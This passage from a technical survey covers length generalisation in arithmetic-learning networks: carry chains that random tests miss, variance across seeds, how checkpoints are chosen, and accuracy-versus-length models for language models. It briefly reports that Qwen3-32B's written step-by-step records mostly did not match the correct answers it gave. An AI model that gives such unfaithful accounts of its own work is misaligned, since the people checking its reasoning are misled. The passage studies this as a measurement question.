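Later work extends multiplication much further by giving each step a small, fixed amount of information. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, counts position coupling among the methods that reach two to three times the training length. The paper arranges the problem as a grid, where the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the product of bit $i$ of one number and bit $j$ of the other. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updates every cell, using only that cell and its immediate neighbours. The partial products move diagonally into the first column, where the network adds them and passes the carries on.

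Longer operands cause no new difficulty because the value of a cell in the first column never exceeds 3, whether there are six partial products or thousands. At each update, the cell keeps a remainder of at most 1 and receives at most one carry and one incoming bit. The network learned this rule from intermediate states of products of 2-bit to 6-bit numbers, and it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error.

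Wei tested 50 pairs at each of the larger sizes, so an error rate of a few per cent at any one size could have gone unnoticed. The grid also contains every product of two bits before the network starts, and the network is trained on the correct result of each update. Transformers and Mamba had the same grid and training and predicted single updates perfectly, but they still failed outside the training range when they had to apply their own updates repeatedly.

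*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) also trains on individual steps. Its network learns binary and decimal multiplication with far fewer examples and a simpler training procedure than the Neural GPU, which learned only from problems and answers.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies the same principle to a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Ordinary software lays out a long multiplication on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and has no access to earlier steps. Multiplication requires only 1,553 different views of this kind, and training covers all of them. A longer second operand adds more steps but no new views. Mohsenvand proves that if the model is correct on every view, it is correct on problems of any size, provided the software follows the procedure correctly. The trained model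 was correct on every view.

Current large language models can also multiply numbers as large as those in Cho's experiments. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, with operands of up to 20 digits. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

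## Rare hard cases that random tests miss

The Neural GPU achieved the largest early extension beyond a training range. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on up to 2,000 bits. It made no errors in addition or multiplication, scored by exact match. The strongest rival network got 88% of 100-bit sums right and no 200-bit sums. The Neural GPU's extension ratio was therefore at least 100, but this was the best of 729 training runs, and only a few others worked at 2,000 bits.

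A year later, Price, Sutskever and colleagues tested networks of the same type on numbers chosen for their structure. The networks got more than 99% of random sums completely right, even when the sums were much longer than those in training. But they typically failed when a carry had to travel through more than about 20 columns in binary, or more than about 6 in decimal. A few of the 1,121 seeds tried for decimal addition produced models that carried much further.

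One multiplication model could multiply 2 by 2 and random 100-digit numbers with less than 1% error on the latter, but when each 2 had 99 leading zeros, its answer contained a long string of 3s and other stray digits. A model picked at random failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Different models failed on different pairs, so combining several models would remove these errors, but all the models had trouble with long carries.

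Later work improved the network. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017), two of five models trained on products of 5-digit numbers got fewer than 1% of 50-digit products wrong. But Price's models had also scored above 99% on random numbers, so a score like this can't rule out the same weakness.

### How often a random sum contains a long carry

Two random decimal digits form 100 equally likely pairs. In 45 of them the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column starts a carry whatever comes in from the right. In 10 pairs they add up to exactly 9, and the column passes on a carry if it receives one. In the other 45 the column stops any carry. A carry therefore starts in a given column with probability 0.45 and gets through each further column with probability 0.1. In a sum of two $n$-digit numbers, the expected number of carries that pass through at least $k$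 further columns is

$$0.45\times 0.1^{k}\times(n-k)$$

For 1,000 random sums of two 30-digit numbers, this gives:

| Further columns passed through | Expected number of carries |
|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1,305 |
| at least 2 | 126 |
| at least 3 | 12 |
| at least 4 | 1.2 |
| at least 5 | 0.11 |
| at least 6 | 0.011 |

Suppose a model works out each carry from the next five columns to the right, and assumes that there is no carry if all five add up to 9. This method fails on 999999+1, but it would have an 89% chance of getting every answer right in a random test of 1,000 sums.

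Larger random tests help very little. A test would need about 1.1 billion random 30-digit sums to contain, on average, one carry that passes through ten further columns. The full grid of McLeish and colleagues, which has about a million sums of numbers with up to 100 digits, should contain only one or two carries that pass through seven further columns.

Longer numbers don't help much either, because the expected number of long carries grows only in proportion to the length. In binary, a column starts a carry with probability 1/4 and passes an incoming carry on with probability 1/2. Even at 2,000 bits, only about one random sum in 2,100 has a carry that passes through 20 further columns. A network that failed on all of these sums and no others would score above 99.9%, so the 2015 result and the 2016 failures are compatible.

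Carries at the two limits that Price and colleagues found are also about equally rare. A carry has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 20 binary columns, and about the same chance of getting through 6 decimal columns. This suggests that the networks handled carries up to about the length that appeared often enough in training.

### Training on long carries

Price and colleagues added long carries to the training set, using 20-digit numbers, in which a carry can travel at most 20 columns. The trained model then usually got carries of length 20 right, but not carries of length 30. A carry of length 30 also needs longer numbers than any in training, but the length of the numbers alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since these networks could add random 100-digit numbers.

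Transformers can have a similar limit, sometimes at a much shorter distance. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) describe a one-layer model with 99% accuracy that answered 0901 instead of 1001 to 555+446. The model carried from the units to the tens but not from the tens to the hundreds, where it wrote 5+4=9. Training on more examples of this kind made the model train faster but did not reduce its final error.

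Models with two or three layers handled these cases better. Quirke and colleagues changed digits in some of the training problems so that randomly chosen columns added up to 9. These and other hard cases, such as subtractions with negative answers, made up 60% of the training data. Of 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions, and the accurate addition models could carry all the way across sums such as 5555555555+4444444448. Hard examples evidently help if the network can do the required computation. These tests used the same operand lengths as training, so they don't contradict the limit that Price and colleagues found on longer operands.

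### Equal scores on random sums, unequal scores on long chains

Long chains can also reveal differences between models that score almost the same on random tests. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained small masked diffusion models. These models start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order, normally filling in the digit they are most confident about first. Every operand had 32 places in both training and testing, so all the test problems were within the trained length.

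Kim and No compared three training methods. Random masking hides answer digits at random and trains the model to restore them. PAPL gives extra weight to digits that are already easy for the model. PUMA trains on partly completed answers, where the positions the model is most confident about are filled in first. The table shows exact match on 10,000 random sums and on sets of 500 sums with a long chain, which they define as a run of columns that each add up to 9, whether or not a carry enters the run.

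| Training method | Random sums | Chain of at least 4 | At least 12 | At least 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 91.4% | 61.8% | 2.6% |

The three methods scored within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the random test. By the calculation above, 10,000 random sums should contain only two or three chains of five or more columns.

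Random masking also shows that a model can solve rare cases. The 20,000 random sums in the training set most likely contained no chain of seven or more columns, yet the model solved almost every sum with a chain of 28, at least four times the length it had probably seen in training. Calculating how rare a case is therefore shows whether a random test is likely to leave it out, but not how a model will do on it.

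The errors show which rule PUMA's models used in place of the correct one. The digit just above a chain depends on whether a carry comes through the chain. In 751 test cases, the model filled in this digit before any digit in the chain. It always assumed that a carry would arrive if that column's own digits added up to 10 or more, and that none would arrive otherwise. The assumption was true in 441 cases, and the model got the digit right in all of them. It got the other 310 wrong.

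When Kim and No made the same PUMA model fill in its answers from the units upwards, it solved every test sum. The model could apply the column rule, but in its usual order it often wrote a digit before it had the information it needed. PAPL's model scored only 3.0% on the longest chains even when working from the units upwards, so the order alone does not explain its failures.

The longest carry chains are not always the hardest. LLaDA-8B, a pretrained diffusion language model, got 99.5% of ordinary 32-digit sums right without further training. It scored 91.5% on chains of 28 columns but only 87.0% on chains of 8. Bie, Dick and colleagues found in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that many addition errors in ordinary language models also fall next to columns whose total is 9 or 10.

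### Shifted tests for two, three and four operands

With more operands, a long chain is only one of several ways for a sum to be unusual. Zhao and colleagues trained separate models on sums of two, three and four numbers from 0 to 999, with reversed answers. They chose models that scored above 97% on ordinary test problems, then gave them three kinds of unusual problem:

- **Long carries:** every column produces the largest possible carry, as in 999+999.
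- **Correlated operands:** all the numbers share their first two digits, as in 314+316+311+319.
- **Sums near a digit boundary:** the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, as in 890+109 or 928+724+349.

All of these problems are within the training range in size, and only their frequency differs from training. The table gives the accuracies and, in brackets, how often random sampling would produce such a problem, calculated by counting the possible digits.

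| Test set | 2 operands | 3 operands | 4 operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long carries | 99.99% (1 in 8) | 99.48% (1 in 175) | 95.17% (1 in 9,400) |
| Correlated operands | 99.98% (1 in 110) | 99.15% (1 in 11,000) | 97.07% (1 in 1.1 million) |
| Near a digit boundary | 98.03% (1 in 200) | 97.22% (1 in 200) | 95.25% (1 in 200) |

With two operands, the long-carry test is not a rare case, since 13% of random sums qualify. Most columns in these sums start their own carries, so few depend on a carry from far away. The boundary test is harder. In most two-number sums that come to 1000, 1001 or 1002, the carry starts in the units and passes through two columns that each add up to 9. If the answer is 999, all three columns add up to 9 and there is no carry.

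Rarity doesn't explain the differences well. The model did better on correlated sums of four numbers than on long-carry sums of four numbers, even though correlated sums are more than a hundred times rarer and a training set of a million problems should contain about one of them. Perhaps the model did better because correlated sums don't require extreme column totals.

These drops are small, and the one for four operands may be smaller than it looks. The selected model's ordinary accuracy could have been as low as 97%, which would make 95.17% a drop of only about 2 points. By default, the models also chose tokens with some randomness, which can cause errors even when the correct digit is the most probable one. The tests are reasonable evidence of weak spots, but not of a collapse like that of PAPL's model.

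Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999. It reached perfect accuracy on new lists drawn the same way, but stayed below 10% on lists with one number each of one, two, three and four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920. Only about one random list in 57,000 has this form. The researchers responded by changing the training data so that numbers of different lengths, and numbers with the same first digits, occurred much more often.

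### Building a test set that covers the hard cases

For sums of two numbers, carry chain length can be another axis of the test grid. At operand length $n$, a carry can pass through 0 to $n-1$ further columns, which makes $n$ cells. Operand lengths from 1 to 30 then need 465 cells. At 100 problems per cell, the grid has 46,500 problems, compared with 870,000 in the grid of Cho and colleagues.

To fill a cell, the experimenter picks a starting column at random and gives it two digits that add up to at least 10. The next $k$ columns each get one of the ten pairs that add up to 9, the column above them gets a pair that doesn't, and the remaining columns get random digits. With five digits and $k=3$, this can give

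$$24718+35286=60004$$

Each such problem should have a partner with the same chain but no carry at its start. Changing the last digit of the second number from 6 to 1 gives

$$24718+35281=59999$$

Without the partners, a model could pass by assuming that a carry always comes through a run of 9s. These cases are demanding because, as in this pair, changing one input digit can change every digit of the answer.

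Hard cases with more operands are easier to build by working back from the answer. The experimenter picks all but one number at random, chooses a total that ends in several zeros, and calculates the last number by subtraction. For example, 456+327 needs 217 to reach 1000, and the partner problem uses 216 to reach 999. If the last number is negative or too long, the experimenter draws again. This method extends the boundary test of Zhao and colleagues to any operand length. It also works for models that write running totals, because the last step is then a two-number sum with a long carry (783+217). Adding more random operands afterwards puts this hard step in the middle of the calculation.

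The constructed problems have to be varied. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of the language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 128 sums at each of three operand lengths. Each set had 16 sums without carries, 16 with a single isolated carry, 16 with a carry across every digit, and 16 with digit patterns that only suggest a long carry. The other 64 were random sums, balanced by their number of carries. Some problems fell into more than one category, so each set had only 98 different sums. One of the four-digit sums, 9999+1, also appeared in the model's training data. Some of the sums constructed to have long carry chains were easier than more varied sums with shorter chains.

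Results for each kind of problem also need to be compared with how common that kind is. Jelassi and colleagues found that almost all of their models' failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in adjacent columns. But about 98% of random 20-digit sums have both features, so almost all failures would have them even if carries had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy within each category is more informative than the category's share of errors.

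As in an ordinary grid, each kind of hard case needs its own score, because an average can hide a cell where the model fails completely. With 500 problems per cell, even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%.

For short operands, a test can cover every pattern of carries. Each column of a two-number sum starts a carry, passes one on or stops it, so a 10-digit sum has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible patterns, and a test set can include several problems for each. At 30 digits there are about 200 trillion patterns, so the experimenter has to sample by the length of the carry chains instead.

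Carries are the easiest hard cases to predict, but there are others. The failure on 2 times 2 with 99 zeros in front had nothing to do with carries, so if the format pads numbers with zeros, the test set should include small numbers at every padded length. It should also include operands of very different lengths, identical operands, and numbers made up of a single repeated digit. The test still needs a random sample, because it can reveal common errors that the experimenter didn't anticipate.

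## Differences between training runs

Two runs of the same training program can produce models that score the same inside the training range but very differently outside it. Zhou and colleagues trained their best design ten times on sums of up to 40 digits. The runs used the same training problems in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. After 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps, all ten models had a training loss close to zero and were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits. On 100-digit sums, the best model got more than 98% right and two got almost none right.

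Someone who ran this program only once could have published either result. "Trained on 40 digits, adds 100 digits" therefore describes only one model. To describe the training procedure, an experimenter has to report how often it produces such a model.

Results probably vary between runs because the training loss depends only on short sums. Many settings of the weights fit those sums equally well, and once the loss is near zero, nothing in training favours the settings that also work at 100 digits.

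### Starting weights, data order and stopping point

A run's seeds are the numbers that fix its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training problems. To separate these two influences, Zhou and colleagues trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders. Models with the same starting weights still differed widely on long sums, so the order of the data matters by itself. Some starting weights did well with almost any order, but three sets are too few to tell how common such weights are. Cai and colleagues changed only the starting weights, and the five runs in each experiment also gave noticeably different results.

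Accuracy outside the training range also changes during a single run. Zhou's models became nearly perfect on 30-digit sums early in training and stayed that way. Their accuracy on 90-digit sums mostly rose with the FIRE position encoding but fluctuated with other encodings, and sometimes it jumped although accuracy inside the range had not changed. In Cai's experiments, accuracy on 17 to 32 digits fluctuated similarly. A run's score therefore depends partly on when training stops.

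Zhou and colleagues tried two standard ways of making training more stable, but neither removed the differences between runs. Moderate weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, slightly improved the chance of a good run. Dropout at a rate of 20%, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results on long sums much worse.

Models with equal scores inside the training range may still differ there. *NCPU* (2026) describes small networks of cells on a grid that learn binary addition. The researchers retrained the 4-bit adder 13 times and tested every model on all 256 pairs of inputs. Eleven models were always right, and the other two each failed on one pair. A test of 100 random pairs would miss a single failing pair about two times in three.

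### Two clusters of results

Price and colleagues trained the Neural GPU on decimal addition with 1,121 different seeds. For each model, they measured how long a carry had to be before the model got more than half of the sums wrong. In 94% of the models, this limit was 7 to 9 digits. In another 5.5% it was at least 33, in about 1% at least 52, and in the best model 112. Hardly any models fell between 9 and 33, so the average limit, which would be roughly 10 digits, describes almost none of them.

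The models were trained on 20-digit numbers. Most failed on carries that fit well within 20 digits, while a few handled carries much longer than any in training. Nearly all of these models would have scored the same on random sums, which rarely contain long carries.

Getting a better model by training many and keeping the best takes a lot of compute. Price and colleagues estimate that it would take 200 million runs to find a model that handles carries of 1,000 digits, assuming that the share of models that succeed follows a power law in carry length. The estimate is very rough. A power law through their figures of 5% at 33 digits and 1% at 52 digits gives about 3.5 million runs, which is still far too many to be practical.

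Transformers show the same clustering. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models at each of many sizes on sums of up to 35 digits, with index hints and reversed digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the scores clustered near the bottom and the top, with few in between.

Exact match magnifies small differences in per-token accuracy, so it could produce such a gap even between models that differ only slightly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The models still fell into two groups, so the gap reflects a real difference between the models.

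### Best, median and mean

Suppose that a training procedure succeeds in a fraction $p$ of runs and fails completely in the rest. The chance that the best of $k$ runs is a success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.1$ and $k=10$, this probability is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A procedure that fails nine times out of ten will look successful about two times in three if the paper reports only the best of ten runs. The table compares the best run with the median and the mean, counting a success as 100% accuracy and a failure as 0%.

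| Runs that succeed | Best of ten is a success | Median of ten is 100% | Expected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | 30% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 50% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85% | 70% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% |

The best run is enough to support a claim that something is possible. Zhou and colleagues conclude that nothing inherent in the design of transformers prevents length generalisation, and one good model is evidence for that. But one can learn little from it about how reliable their recipe is, which they acknowledge by including "But Not Robustly" in the paper's title.

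Comparing methods by their best runs is fair only if each method had the same number of runs. If two methods each succeed in 10% of runs, the best of ten runs will succeed 65% of the time and the best of three 27%. Zhou and colleagues compare their own best of ten with figures from three other papers, so part of their advantage could come from the number of runs. The Neural GPU's result at 2,000 bits was the best of 729 runs, and that many runs would include a success about half the time even if only one run in a thousand worked.

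*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports tests on strings up to ten times as long as those in training. For each task, it gives the average of the five best runs among those that were perfect within the training range. Models still failed consistently on tasks outside a class that theory links to length generalisation. These failures are more convincing because the choice of runs favoured success.

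*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counts a task as solved inside the range if at least one of five seeds reaches 90% accuracy, after correcting for guessing. A task that doesn't meet this standard may still be learnable, because five runs can miss a rare success. If 10% of runs would succeed, all five would fail 59% of the time.

Cho and colleagues report the median of at least four runs, which a single lucky run can't raise much. But a grid of medians may not match any actual model. If three models each fail in a different third of the grid and are perfect elsewhere, the median is perfect in every cell. Medians of so few runs are also uncertain, so chance may explain why Cho's two-layer model did better than the six-layer one.

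The mean accuracy uses every run, but it combines how many runs succeed with how accurate the successful models are. The addition grids of McLeish and colleagues show the mean accuracy of three models, so a cell at 67% could mean that two models are perfect and one fails completely, or that all three get a third of the sums wrong.

Reporting a standard deviation with the mean does not fully show how training runs differ. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports both over three seeds. If two runs scored 100% and one scored 0%, the mean would be 67% and the standard deviation 58 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side of the mean would span 9% to 124%. Listing the three scores is clearer and takes no more space.

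Average accuracy across training runs can fall while the successful models get better. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. As they made four-layer models wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The average among runs that scored above 50% rose throughout, so the overall average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

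### A pass mark and a success rate

Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, proposed reporting the success rate directly. They studied the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), a network layer from 2018 that receives each number as a single value instead of as digits. In their task, the network receives 100 numbers and has to learn which ones belong to each of two overlapping groups of 25, add up each group, and combine the two sums, for example by multiplying them. Training uses numbers from 1 to 2, and the test uses numbers from 2 to 6.

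Earlier work on these units reported the mean squared error of a single run. It is hard to tell from that error whether the model has learned the operation, and one badly failed run can dominate an average. Madsen and Johansen instead set a pass mark equal to the error of a nearly perfect solution whose weights for adding up the groups are off by 0.00001. They trained each model with 100 seeds and counted how many runs passed.

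For multiplication, a unit built only for multiplication and division passed in 31% of runs. The full NALU, which also has to learn to choose between its multiplication and addition parts, never passed. For addition, the full NALU passed in 14% of runs, while the unit built for addition and subtraction passed in every run. No model learned division.

Each success rate comes with a 95% interval, because 100 runs are only a sample of all possible seeds. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs passes, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

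$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 31 passes in 100 runs, this gives an interval of 23% to 41%. For no passes, it gives 0% to 4%, so the full NALU might still learn multiplication in up to 1 in 25 runs. An average with a standard error would give a zero-width interval in that case, as if failure were certain.

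The pass mark is partly arbitrary. Zhao, Qin and colleagues use 20% for addition, and Price and colleagues use 99% on longer problems. The choice matters little when scores form two distant clusters, since few runs lie between them. When scores are spread evenly, a different pass mark can change the success rate considerably, and the individual scores are more informative than the rate.

Price and colleagues also used success rates to compare versions of the Neural GPU, with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks. In the largest standard version they compared, all runs got below 1% error on training problems, but only 53% did so on longer ones. In a smaller version, batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, let every run reach that threshold on training problems but cut the success rate on longer ones from 53% to 24%. Most other changes altered the rate by less than 10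 points, which 15 runs on one task could not detect, since eight passes in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 75%.

Success rates are comparable between papers only if the rest of the set-up is the same. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) found in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* that papers on units like the NALU used different settings for a popular experiment, so their results could not be compared directly. They therefore retested the existing arithmetic units under one set-up.

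### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Because accuracy on long sums rises and falls during training, the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of seed. Suppose a model's accuracy on 100-digit sums varies between 20% and 90% over 50 checkpoints. An experimenter who tests all of them on 100-digit sums and keeps the best will report 90%.

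The 90% doesn't measure what training on short sums achieves by itself, because the experimenter used correct answers to 100-digit sums to choose the checkpoint. The selected checkpoint may be that accurate on 100-digit sums, but someone who had only short problems could not have identified it. Picking the best of ten seeds by their scores on long sums creates the same problem.

Researchers can instead choose a checkpoint by its performance inside the training range. Madsen and Johansen tested their models outside the range every 1,000 steps but chose the best step using a separate set of problems drawn from inside it. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* uses the checkpoint with the lowest loss on such a set. For addition with one of its seeds, all six models compared had their lowest loss at the last checkpoint, step 2,000.

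Choosing a checkpoint by its in-range score has a drawback, because in-range scores often barely predict accuracy on longer problems. In Zhou's runs, these scores were nearly perfect from early on, so choosing by them is close to picking a checkpoint at random. In the example above, the reported score could be anything from 20% to 90%, and the experimenter might discard the best model. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate, but an average over many seeds fairly represents what a user could expect with only short problems for choosing a checkpoint.

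A compromise for a model trained on up to 40 digits is to select a checkpoint with 50-digit sums and test it with 100-digit sums. Because the 50-digit answers were used to select the model, the extension ratio should be 100/50 = 2 rather than 100/40 = 2.5. If the goal is simply a model that adds long numbers, selecting with long sums is sensible, since a computer can easily generate the answers. The experimenter then needs fresh sums for the final score, because the best of many checkpoints will usually have had some luck on the sums used to select it.

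### Success rates at different model sizes

Wei reports success rates for the grid-based network that multiplies binary numbers, over ten seeds at four sizes. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula.

| Parameters | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| 161 | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 321 | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| 641 | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |

Three runs of the smallest network found a working rule, so a network that size can represent one. Of the other seven runs, five misaligned the carries and two gradually drifted away from the right answer. The difference in reliability between the 81-parameter and 321-parameter networks is too large to plausibly be chance, but ten runs are too few to tell whether 321 parameters are more reliable than 161.

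In the addition experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, once models were large enough for any run to succeed, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The most common score, however, jumped suddenly once successes outnumbered failures. A single run is most likely to get the most common score, so a study with one run per size could mistake the size where the jump occurs for the smallest size at which a model can learn addition.

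In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in Pythia, a family of small language models with ten training runs per size. They tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which involves no arithmetic. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

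More capacity does not always make success more reliable. Zhou and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in the spread between runs when they increased model size from 25 million to 268 million parameters. The largest addition models of Zhao, Qin and colleagues have only about 40 million parameters, if their layers have the usual proportions, so the benefit of size may level off. Some failures also do not depend on chance. When Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained one-layer models to count, every run was nearly perfect within the training range and failed outside it, however wide the layer was.

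## Language models whose training range is unknown

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers made the training set themselves, so they knew its range. Commercial language models learn from huge collections of text and from further training on problems that their developers seldom publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, for example, whether the training data of GPT-6.1 Sol included 300-digit sums. A researcher can still test such a model on sums of many lengths and plot its accuracy, but can't mark where the training range ends or calculate an extension ratio, which requires knowing the largest training size.

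### "Hard" in place of "outside"

In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and other models of the time on 401 arithmetic problems. They acknowledged that they didn't know which problems were inside the models' training range, so they compared an easy group, which the training text might well contain, with a hard group, which they considered very unlikely to appear there. GPT-4 solved 100% of the easy problems and 67% of the hard ones.

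The hard group included logarithms, trigonometry, sums and differences of numbers with up to 12 digits, and products of numbers with up to 5. GPT-4 got 24 of the 25 long sums and differences right and all 25 products wrong. A problem can be hard because training rarely included anything like it, or because it takes more steps. Multiplying two 5-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products and then several additions, so it would be harder than a 12-digit sum even if both were equally common in the training data. These scores are out of date, since the best current models multiply 20-digit numbers, but the same ambiguity affects tests of newer models.

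Open training data help only partly. Dalton chose Olmo-3 because its developers publish the data from its later training stages, and found few of the 4-digit and 6-digit test sums there. The sums may still have appeared in the model's earlier training on general text. No model could add long operands by recall, so for those a count of training sums at each length would be more useful than a search for exact matches.

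### A formula for accuracy against length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, work out how accuracy should fall if a model follows a correct procedure but makes small errors in carrying it out. They compare the real model with an imaginary ideal one that always produces the right token, and make four assumptions:

- The real model behaves like the ideal one with slightly wrong parameters, which are the same at every problem length.
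- Before choosing each token, the model computes a vector, and it chooses wrongly if this vector is further from the ideal one than a fixed threshold.
- The largest such deviation in an answer has components in $q$ independent directions, and each component follows a bell curve centred on zero. Roughly, $q$ counts the wrong tokens that compete seriously with the right one.
- The width of the bell curve grows in proportion to the problem's length $c$, because the model pays some attention to irrelevant tokens, and longer problems have more of them.

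An answer is right if even its largest deviation stays below the threshold. The probability of this is

$$a(c)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{q/(2rc^2)}t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

where $r$ measures the noise per token and the gamma function $\Gamma$ scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. With $q=2$ the formula reduces to

$$a(c)=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

so accuracy stays close to 100% for short problems and then drops quickly. Independent errors would produce a much slower decline, which Raju and Netrapalli found did not fit their data well. The table uses their fitted values for DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition ($r=0.00389$, $q=2.33$) and compares them with a constant, independent risk per digit that gives the same accuracy at 10 digits.

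| Operand length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula | over 99.9% | 93% | 45% | 12% |
| Independent errors | 97% | 93% | 87% | 76% |

The tests covered DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which reasoned in writing before they answered. There were eight tasks, including addition, multiplication, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, usually with 200 problems per length. The formula fitted most of the results well. On ordinary addition it fitted DeepSeek R1 and Flash but failed completely for Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length.

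Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. They therefore wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and prescribes seven steps: split both numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, carry, reverse the result and join it up. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula too. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because the new prompt also changed how much the model wrote down. The prompt also helped DeepSeek R1, raising the length at which it gets half of its sums right from about 19 digits to about 36, according to the fitted formula.

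With another prompt, Flash rewrote the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, attaching each digit to a power of $x$. The powers mark the digits' positions, much like the index hints that Zhou's group used in training. For multiplying a number by 7,869, the length at which the formula predicts 50% accuracy rose from about 8 digits to about 17, without any change to the model.

A good fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism behind the formula, because the formula fits equally well on average if the bell curve's width grows only with the square root of the length, as it would if the small errors were uncorrelated. Bie and colleagues found that wrong carries in frontier models looked largely like independent random failures. Carry errors and misaligned operands together accounted for 62.9% of the addition errors of GPT-5, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5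 Pro. The misalignments were often related to how the tokenizer splits numbers.

Whatever the mechanism, the formula doesn't include the training range, yet its curve for DeepSeek R1 falls from 93% to 45% between 10 and 20 digits. A steep drop in a language model's accuracy is therefore not enough to determine where its training data ended.

### Giving the model the rule

If a model's training is unknown, an experimenter can at least make sure that it has the rule by putting it in the prompt. Barman and colleagues did this with a recursive procedure for addition. It keeps track of the remaining digits of both numbers, the carry and the digits of the answer so far. Each step adds the last digits and the carry, puts the new digit in front of the answer, and removes the last digit from each number. For 95+17, the states are:

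| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Neither number has any digits left, so the final carry goes in front and the result is 112. The models had to write out every state and then the sum, for 100 problems at each length from 5 to 35 digits. Qwen3-32B, an open model run with its separate reasoning mode off, got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits and 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero over the same range.

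Qwen3-32B mostly didn't get its correct answers by following the rule. According to the paper's main text, it executed the rule correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums. The appendix contradicts this, reporting no correct executions even under more lenient scoring. For 55900+40560, the model shortened both numbers properly but added a 0 to the answer at every step, and then gave the correct sum, 96460. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, it removed the right digits in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, no better than always writing the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its last recorded state.

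The prompt with the rule still helped on long sums. At 35 digits, the same model got 39% right with the rule, 26% when asked only for the answer, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. It is unclear why a mostly wrong record should help. The copies of the two shrinking numbers were nearly always right and may have made it easier to line up the columns. Most of the other models did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts.

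### Direct answers and written reasoning

As these percentages show, a model's accuracy at a given length depends on what it writes before the answer. To measure direct answers, the experimenter has to leave the model no room to write anything else. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models prompts that ended in an equals sign and stopped each response after ten tokens. On 16,991 multiplications of up to 3 by 4 digits, the models scored between 25.0% and 60.8%.

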